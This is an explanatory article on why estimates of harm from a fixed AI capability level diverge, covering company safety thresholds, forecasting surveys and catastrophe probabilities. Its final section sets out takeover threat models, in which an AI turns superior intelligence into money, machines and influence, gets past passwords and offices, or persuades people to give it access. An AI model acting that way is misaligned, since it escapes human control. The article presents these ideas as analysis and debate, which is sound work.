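# How dangerous a given level of AI capability would be: why estimates of its physical and economic effects differ

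## What it means to hold an AI capability level fixed

The danger of an AI capability is the harm that would follow if AI systems could do a stated set of tasks, such as writing software without supervision, designing a virus or running a factory. Forecasters, economists, governments and AI companies all estimate this danger, and their estimates differ widely, even among people who agree about what the systems could do. A *capability level* is a stated set of tasks that AI systems can do at a stated cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses them for those tasks. For example, an AI system that could do the work of every paralegal in a country has reached that level even if no law firm has bought it.

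Arguments about AI often mix three questions: when a capability will arrive, what it would do, and what anyone should do about it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separate these questions for the economy, asking whether AI will advance, what would then happen to growth, work and inequality, and which policies would be best. The same division works for harm, and a person can hold almost any combination of answers. Someone may think that superhuman AI is fifty years away and would be lethal, while a colleague expects it next year and thinks it would change little. The danger of a given capability falls under the second question, which seems to account for much of the dispute. Among the experts Karger and colleagues surveyed, disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable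 AI, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress.

A *conditional forecast* predicts an outcome on the assumption that AI has reached a stated capability level, which leaves out the question of when it will get there. Ordinary forecasts combine the chance of reaching the level with the effects of reaching it, and this can hide disagreement about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 2%. The first thinks AI is 80% likely to reach the relevant level by then, and that catastrophe is 2.5% likely if it does. The second thinks AI is 4% likely to reach the level, and that catastrophe is 50% likely if it does. Their overall forecasts are the same, but the second person thinks catastrophe is twenty times as likely once AI reaches that level.

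A careful forecast that assumes a given level of AI capability also specifies a year, because the effects depend partly on what else exists at the time. AI that outperformed people at most tasks in 2030 would arrive in a world with roughly today's hospitals, power grids and stock of robots, whereas the same AI in 2060 could also use whatever people had built in the meantime.

### Levels stated as tasks or as shares of human work

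Karger and colleagues describe their levels by example. Their survey has three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a human can.
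- In the *rapid scenario* AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers compress years of research into months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory in the world.

Respondents are told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not whether it has been adopted, so regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing organisations might still delay its use. They are also told to count a capability as achieved only if an AI system can perform the task as cheaply and reliably as humans do today.

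The weakness of a list of tasks is that real systems don't improve evenly across it. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls current capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. Karger and colleagues dealt with this by asking respondents to pick the scenario that fitted best on balance. That is reasonable for a survey, but two people answering about the rapid scenario may therefore picture different machines, one of them good at laboratory work but poor at kitchen tasks.

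Another approach is to define the level as a share of human work. "Powerful AI" might mean AI that is better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The threshold's meaning depends largely on whether domains are weighted equally, by hours worked, or by wages paid. The remaining 5% could be trivial or could contain a *bottleneck*, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

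A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence avoids counting domains by asking how much output a sector would lose if all the humans in it vanished. For farming the answer is, and always has been, 100%, since tractors left to themselves grow nothing. The post then marks three points:

- *Adequacy*: the loss first falls below 100%, so that machines can just barely carry on alone.
- *Parity*: removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people.
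- *Supremacy*: removing the people would raise output, as it already does in chess.

The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, and would fall to zero without farmers. The post counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%, which is somewhat past parity. The author concedes that 25% is arbitrary, and thinks a change of definition can double or triple the median forecast of the time until powerful AI arrives, for people who expect it within a few years. Estimates of harm should be at least as sensitive to the definition, because a sector at adequacy would still be crippled by losing its people, while a sector at supremacy has no economic use for them.

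### Levels stated as dangers

AI companies start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the ability that would make it likely. A *capability threshold* is a capability level that companies or regulators single out because they believe crossing it changes the risk or calls for new safeguards. Such thresholds began as voluntary company policy. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

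OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. A model at the Critical threshold opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

- In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or that it can complete the whole engineering cycle itself when someone connects it to equipment.
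- In cybersecurity, High covers automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level instruction.
- In AI self-improvement, High is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

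In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old thresholds still governed the release of the GPT-6 Astra model a few weeks later. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra met it and announced a broad release with stronger safeguards. Reaching a threshold therefore fixes what the model can do, but not who may use it or with what safeguards.

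Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists (a footnote suggests hundreds) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that might act against their developers' intentions, depends not only on ability but also on whether people rely heavily on the systems and have given them extensive access to sensitive assets.

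Anthropic's remaining threshold, automated research, is quantified more carefully than any other in these documents. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy takes to mean within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling refers to results. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms together, a doubled year brings two ninefold gains, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that. Anthropic (2026) added this clarification after readers pointed out that the earlier wording allowed either meaning. In February the company also admitted that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

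Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds mitigations. The April update added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the addition but criticises the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

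Each company still sets its own thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Such a limit is defined relative to human ability, so it would shift if people became more capable.

### What the definitions leave open

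Even people who accept the same definition can make different assumptions about what it leaves out. Karger and colleagues fix cost and reliability at human levels, and Anthropic allows a factor of five on cost for automated research. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold doesn't specify a cost or a success rate. A model that breaks into a hardened system once in a hundred attempts would be a serious threat if the attacker could retry unnoticed, but close to useless if the plan allowed only one try.

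Descriptions of a capability level usually omit the number of copies too. A thousand AI researchers and ten million are at the same capability level if each can do the same work at the same price, but nobody would expect them to have the same consequences. The rapid scenario includes capable robots without saying how many exist. Access is the least settled of all. A model might be kept inside one company, offered with safeguards that block dangerous requests, or available for anyone to download. Someone who hears "AI can now do X" and assumes anyone can download the model will naturally estimate more harm than someone who assumes access is restricted.

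### Yardsticks of harm

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a cyberattack could count as severe without killing anyone. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and sets no general numerical threshold. For new biological and chemical weapons, its benchmark is consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Other writers care mainly about human extinction or about *takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's main decisions against human wishes, though everyone might survive.

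One person can consistently give a capability a 10% chance of causing severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. Two people who each quote a different one of these figures may therefore not disagree. Slow harms are easy to overlook when definitions of harm differ. OpenAI tracks a category only if the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas Bengio and colleagues count labour-market disruption and the erosion of human autonomy among the risks of AI.

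Developers also compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI judges a model's help to a would-be weapon maker against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's footnote on new weapons suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model may add little beyond last year's model and still add a lot beyond either baseline.

### From capability to harm

A capability by itself hurts nobody. Take an AI system that can plan and run an attack on a regional power grid. Four more things have to happen before people suffer badly from it:

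1. *Access to means.* Someone with the motive, or the system acting on its own, has to get hold of the capability with its safeguards off, along with the money, accounts and network connections that the attack needs.
2. *Physical effect.* Commands on a screen have to open breakers and damage transformers. Many digital intrusions never get as far as moving anything.
3. *Speed.* The damage has to spread faster than engineers can isolate and repair it.
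4. *Failure of defences.* Back-up generators, neighbouring grids and emergency services have to prove inadequate.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two analysts agree that AI has reached the level in question, and each estimates the probability of every later step.

| Step | Analyst A | Analyst B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to means | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Physical effect | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
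| Speed | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Failure of defences | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| All four | 6% | 0.02% | 300 |

Analyst A thinks most of the steps could go either way and analyst B thinks each one is unlikely, so neither holds an extreme view about any single step. But their estimates for the individual steps differ by factors of three to five, which multiply to a factor of 300. A risk as high as A's estimate would dominate a government's planning, while a government might reasonably leave one as low as B's to specialists.

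The multiplication is valid only if each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The figure for defences has to be the chance that they fail *given that* an attacker has already obtained the means, caused damage and outpaced repairs. People find this hard to estimate and often give the chance of each step on its own. Suppose that half of all possible worlds are badly prepared, with a 0.9 chance of each step going wrong, and that the other half are well prepared, with a chance of 0.1. Averaged over both, each step has a probability of 0.5, and four of them multiply to about 6%. The true answer is about 33%, because in the badly prepared worlds all four steps tend to go wrong together. Dependence can also lower the combined probability, since a clumsy first attack may alert the defenders and make the later steps less likely.

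The estimate also depends on the choice of steps. An analyst who divides the same chain into ten steps and gives each a generous-sounding probability of 0.8 gets an overall probability of 11%. That figure is a finding about the risk if the ten steps are separate hurdles, and otherwise a result of how the chain was divided.

There is also usually more than one route to the same harm. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and a long blackout could result from at least the first two. If A saw five independent routes, each with a 6% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27%. For B, with five routes at 0.02% each, it would be about 0.1%. These totals again depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all five routes depended on the same failure of emergency services, they would tend to succeed or fail together,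 and A's total would fall back towards 6%. Correlation between routes therefore lowers the combined total, even though correlation between the steps of a single route raises the estimate for that route above the simple product.

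## How far apart the estimates are at the same capability level

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Each forecaster made their own assumptions about what AI would be able to do. A few recent surveys instead collect conditional forecasts, in which everyone assumes the same capability level.

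### Growth, work and wealth in the rapid scenario

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey of this kind between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 *superforecasters* (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own beliefs about AI, and then assuming that the slow, moderate or rapid scenario had come true by 2030. For growth and participation in the rapid scenario, they gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought the truth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

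The table shows their answers for the rapid scenario. Growth is the annual average for 2045–49, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one at the start of 2050. "Middle half" is the range of best guesses after removing the lowest and highest quarters.

| Group | Growth: median best guess | Growth: middle half | Growth: median low and high figures | Participation: median best guess | Participation: middle half |
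|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% | 1.0% and 7.0% | 55% | 50–60% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% | 2.3% and 9.3% | 54% | 44–61% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% | 1.0% and 7.0% | 55% | 36–60% |
| General public | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% | 2.5% and 7.1% | 58% | 50–63% |

The median economist expected growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s when not given an AI scenario to assume, and the median AI expert expected 3.0%. Assuming the rapid scenario adds one percentage point to the median forecast for economists and a little over two for AI experts. Every group's median is far below the 30% growth discussed in some of the economics literature.

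Answers varied widely around the median within each group. About a quarter of the AI experts gave a best guess of 10% or more for annual economic growth. At 10%, an economy doubles in just over seven years, compared with twenty years at 3.5%. The groups' medians for labor force participation are close together, but about a quarter of the superforecasters expected it to fall from 62% today to 36% or lower. Karger and colleagues also compared their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that is surveyed regularly about AI. The panel answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026, and the middle half of its computer scientists' answers on participation ranged from 30% to 57%.

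Part of the fall in participation to 55% that economists expected is due to an ageing population. They expected 59% in the slow scenario, and Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of about four points, or roughly 10 million people, to AI. Economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71% in 2023 and a level last seen in 1939. Superforecasters expected 75%.

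In their written explanations for expecting so little extra growth from machines that outperform people at most tasks, economists most often cited the decades between the arrival of electricity, cars and personal computers and any measurable gain in productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues report that the respondents who forecast the fastest growth for 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, and that some of them doubted American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

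### Splitting the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the spread comes from disagreement about the pace of AI and how much from disagreement about its effects. Their method has four steps.

1. They fit a probability distribution to each respondent's low, middle and high figures, once for the all-things-considered forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
2. From these two distributions, and the probability that the respondent gave to the rapid scenario, they work out what the same person must believe about the slow and moderate scenarios taken together.
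3. They pool everyone. This amounts to drawing a scenario at random according to the group's probabilities, then drawing a forecaster, then drawing an outcome from that forecaster's distribution for that scenario. The variance of the outcomes is the total to be explained.
4. They split the total into variance *between* scenarios (average outcomes differ from one scenario to another) and variance *within* scenarios. They then split each of these into the uncertainty that individual forecasters have and the disagreement among forecasters.

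For the economists, the shares come out as follows.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about effects within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

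Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement was about effects. For growth in 2030, disagreement about effects accounted for 16.1% of the variance, and disagreement about the scenario accounted for 0.3%. Among AI experts, disagreement about effects made up 62% of the variance in participation in 2050, and disagreement about the scenario made up less than 1%.

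The between-scenario share of the variance is about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from individual forecasters being unsure which scenario to expect, and only 0.3% from forecasters expecting different scenarios. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, passes on a loose summary that attributes the whole share, 5.2%, to disagreement about AI capabilities.

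The ratio of fifty to one is less decisive than it looks, because of how the last term works. Disagreement about the scenario contributes

*g*² × Var(*p*)

to the total, where *g* is the gap between the pooled average outcomes in the rapid scenario and in the other two, and *p* is the probability that each forecaster gives to the rapid scenario. If the group thinks on average that the scenario makes little difference to growth, *g* is small, and people can disagree wildly about the pace of AI without adding much to the variance.

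Karger and colleagues include an invented example with the opposite result, in which disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is makes up 11% of the variance and disagreement about its effects makes up 3%. Forecaster A gives the scenario a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The gap *g* is more than five percentage points in this example, while the real economists' figures for 2050 imply a gap of about one and a half.

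All else equal, *g* would have to be about twelve points for economists' disagreement about the scenario to matter as much as their disagreement about effects. In practice, a group with some members who expected such a jump would probably also disagree more about effects. But the small share for capabilities partly reflects the economists' belief that capabilities will not change growth very much, so the result should not be applied to people who think they will.

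The method has some smaller problems. It treats slow and moderate as one scenario, so two economists who disagree about which of them is more likely appear to disagree about effects. Median growth for 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so the share of disagreement misattributed this way is probably only a percent or two of the total. The pooled analysis also caps growth at 10%, which trims the forecasts of the AI experts who differ most from everyone else. Some answers were dropped because they were incoherent. For economists, the share dropped was 11% to 21%, depending on the question, according to the paper's text, but 6% to 16% according to its table.

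### The case that the dispute is about capabilities

The economist Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in his 2025 essay *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth*, which Karger and colleagues quote and dispute. He thinks forecasters largely agree about the economics, including how fast firms adopt new technology and how well AI can replace human services, but disagree about how good AI will get. Some published work fits this view, because economists who accepted the same equations could still get very different numbers by assuming different capabilities. Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth assumes modest near-term automation. The models of explosive growth that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review assume that AI can automate both production and research.

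In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that sincere disagreements about AI in general are also usually about future capabilities. He sorts people into three groups by the capabilities they take seriously. The first accepts only what AI can already do, the second expects it to do most digital work, and the third expects it to do approximately everything better than people. He places most economists in the first group at best. People who expect more capable systems also see more danger, so disagreement about harm largely follows from disagreement about capabilities.

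Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, agrees with the survey and traces the divide to economists' belief in "weak links", or bottlenecks in production. That belief is about AI's effects, so someone can hold it and still expect extremely capable AI.

A comparison with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also weakly supports the survey's conclusion. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. But the two groups expected similar effects if that scenario happened, with median growth by 2050 of 4.0% on the panel and 3.5% in the main survey.

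Both sides may be right about different groups of people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, in which forecasters could assume any level of AI capability, and their assumptions differed enormously. Karger and colleagues gave all their respondents the same description of AI, and large differences remained. They add that their respondents may not include the people with the most extreme expectations of AI progress. Zvi's third group expects systems well beyond the rapid scenario, and a survey that stops at "better than humans at most tasks" cannot measure how much that expectation matters. This is a serious gap for estimates of danger, since much of the worry about AI concerns those systems.

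### Deaths and large-scale damage

The same scenarios have been less common in surveys about catastrophe, but there is one good example. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, over 800 million today, are dead by its end. The median expert gave these probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI:

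| By the end of | After slow progress to 2030 | After rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress, was 15%. Experts who attributed a large share of that risk to AI argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. The experts also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

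These are medians, and a median of 10% would be the same whether the most worried quarter of the panel had answered 15% or 60%. Economists' forecasts for growth and participation were more spread out in the rapid scenario than in their all-things-considered forecasts, and there is even less history to guide forecasts of mass death from AI than forecasts of growth. So a reader who treats 10% as the settled view of experts is probably assuming far more agreement than exists.

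The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters came out above the experts here, whereas in earlier long-range forecasting studies specialists tended to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. People who roughly agree on the chance of a disaster this size can still disagree widely on the chance of an enormous one. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The question did not specify how capable AI would be, so the answers combine beliefs about capabilities with beliefs about effects.

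*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports very different estimates. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The figure was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks.

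One panel estimates a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from a single category of AI risk, while another estimates the chance of any AI catastrophe at 1% in the rapid scenario and 0.08% in the slow one. The first figure is more than 20 times the second and about 270 times the third.

Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Their threshold for deaths is about 800 times lower than the other panel's, and an outcome can qualify without any deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute used $100 billion in damage for its smaller event. Experts on its panel who were asked to suppose that this event would happen gave a 25% chance that it would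 come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% gives about 15%, which is close to many of the Delphi figures.

The match is rough, because multiplying two medians needn't give the median of the product, and because some real difference probably remains. The Delphi experts gave more than 15% to several individual risks, even though the 15% covers every kind of AI event, including one that kills 50 people. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and their experts could nominate themselves for the study and rated only risks in their specialty. They warn against reading the 18 figures as separate chances of disaster, since the risks overlap and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Their data also don't show what kind of catastrophe each expert had in mind. The 12.8% for false or misleading information presumably reflects financial losses and damage to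 institutions more than a million deaths.

The Delphi study also did not hold capability fixed, and left each expert to assume how good AI would be by 2030. Its two scenarios differ in policy. In the one with "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

### Whether everyone pictured the same AI

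Even when a survey stated a capability level, respondents may not all have pictured the same one. Karger and colleagues describe the rapid scenario in one place as AI that surpasses humans at "many" tasks and in another as AI that does so at "most". They acknowledge that respondents could picture different mixes of abilities, and that one could imagine AI that barely fits the description while another imagines AI that far exceeds it. In that case, some of what they count as disagreement about effects would be disagreement about capabilities.

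The researchers think the problem is limited, because respondents who departed from the scenario description mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. This is a reasonable defence of the variance decomposition, since a shared misreading doesn't create much disagreement, but it does shift the median. If many economists assumed less capable robots than the description specified, their 3.5% is a forecast for a weaker scenario than the one they were given.

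The dates make the estimates harder to compare than the wording does. The scenarios describe AI only in 2030, not in the decades that follow. Someone forecasting to 2050 under slow progress might assume that AI overtakes people in 2038, and a forecast to 2100 requires assumptions about seventy years. Respondents seem to have made assumptions like these in their catastrophe forecasts. The median risk under rapid progress is about twelve times as high as under slow progress for the period to 2030, but only five times as high to 2050 or 2100, perhaps because AI in the slow scenario has time to catch up. The 2% and 10% figures therefore compare late arrival of advanced AI with early arrival, and the capability itself could raise the risk by more than a factor of five.

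The 2030 forecasts have the reverse problem, because growth "in 2030" is an average over 2025–29 and most of that period comes before AI has reached the level in question. The economists' median forecast of 3.3% is therefore weak evidence of what such AI would do.

Critics of the survey find the 3.5% figure for the late 2040s the hardest to reconcile with the scenario. Economic models can give much higher growth for less automation. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) get growth of 15% a year in an extreme scenario where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a model called GATE gives world growth of 12% once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even after the modellers add several sources of delay.

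These results don't directly contradict the economists' forecasts, because the models assume that AI is doing the work, while the survey assumed only that it could. The economists expected a long lag between AI being able to do work and actually doing it. In the rapid scenario, they thought generative AI would assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, and assisting with an hour of work is much less than doing it. Their forecasts also imply that a falling number of workers would hold growth down, because they expected output per worker to rise by 4.0% a year, faster than the economy as a whole.

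Still, the economists' forecasts are odd given the scenario's assumption that robots in 2030 can help in any home or factory in the world, as cheaply and reliably as a person. They put unemployment in 2050 at 6% and have care and service jobs growing from 46% of the labour force to 57%. This could happen if customers insist on human carers, or if laws and habits keep machines out, but those obstacles would have to be very durable, because any firm that got round them could cut its costs. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that their survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question and respondents may have stayed too close to it. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave only a 10% chance of growth above 7%, so most of them considered results like those of the two models very unlikely.

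## Whether more capability means more power

The economists who expected AI in the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to annual growth were assuming that a capability can exist for decades without having much effect. Many people who worry about AI assume that a sufficiently capable system would find ways to use its capabilities. The two groups disagree about *power*, the ability to change the world as one wishes, which depends on access, resources and other people's responses as well as on capability.

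### The argument from human dominance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case that capability brings power in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, they write that human abilities put the fate of the planet in our hands and not in the hands of chimpanzees, and that the difference has something to do with our brains. They don't think the argument needs a precise definition of intelligence, since a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

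1. Humans control what happens to other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI systems can become much more intelligent than humans.
3. A system with that advantage could turn it into access to computers and machines, money, influence over people, and new technology.
4. Anyone who has enough of these things controls physical outcomes, with or without a body.
5. Therefore a much more intelligent AI would be powerful, even if nobody meant it to be.

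The conclusion concerns what such a system could do. Whether it would want to take control is a separate matter.

The argument needs a careful definition of "intelligent". In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which is prediction and steering, much as a physicist might define an engine as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. Steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. But if steering includes getting the outcome, premise 3 is true by definition, and nobody could establish premise 2 without first showing that AI can become powerful. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes running into this problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether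 that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

The argument is informative only if capability is measured separately from power, such as by a list of tasks, and there is some reason to expect a system that can do those tasks to become powerful.

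### Where human power came from

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the first premise as it stands. They think people who want to know what AI will do to the world should study power, not intelligence. Steve Newman, summarising their historical evidence in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, writes that modern humans control far more of their environment than their genetically almost identical ancestors did. The brain hardly changed, so it can't explain the increase. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute it to tools and to people's ability to absorb other intelligences into their own.

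Other researchers put more weight on culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article by Henry Farrell and colleagues, suggests that humans may owe their evolutionary success to their ability to learn from other people's experience, first through language and later through writing, print and film. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi add that seeing large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. On their view, premise 3 is about the wrong thing, since any power would belong to the people and organisations that use the models.

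The historical point seems correct but doesn't refute the premise entirely. A chimpanzee that grows up in a library learns nothing from the books. Human brains were necessary for human power, though not sufficient, and people with stone tools had already spread to every continent except Antarctica. Culture is also the part of the human advantage that AI can acquire most easily, because developers train models on much of the written record. Training doesn't give the models factories, bank accounts or armies. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore supports the claim that AI could have the knowledge to do what people do, but it is weaker evidence that AI would have the means.

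*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* points out another difference between early humans and AI. When early humans gained power, nobody already controlled access to it. An AI would have to get past human inventions such as property, passwords and public office, or persuade someone to give it access. The post expresses doubt that any individual in history has turned intelligence into power as quickly and drastically as some AI scenarios require, although it says a clever enough superintelligence could do so.

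In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, found closer precedents in the Spanish and Portuguese conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they had better weapons and more experience of this kind of war. They also had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened the defenders. The conquest therefore shows that a small group with modest advantages can overturn a large state by exploiting its divisions, but it doesn't show that intelligence was the advantage that mattered.

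### Whether people are already near the ceiling

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, so they also reject premise 2 if "humans" means humans with good tools. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts all the premises. It compares the objection to a 2017 joke paper "proving" that no machine can ever be larger than a human, because size has no single definition and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either alone. The joke paper's conclusion is false, since a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

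That answers the complaint about definitions, but not the comparison to assisted humans. If everybody has AI help, an AI working alone has an advantage only at tasks where the human partner adds nothing. Chess is one of them, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a human paired with a chess engine can hardly do better than follow its moves. They attribute this to human slowness and expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and keep people in charge overall.

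They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

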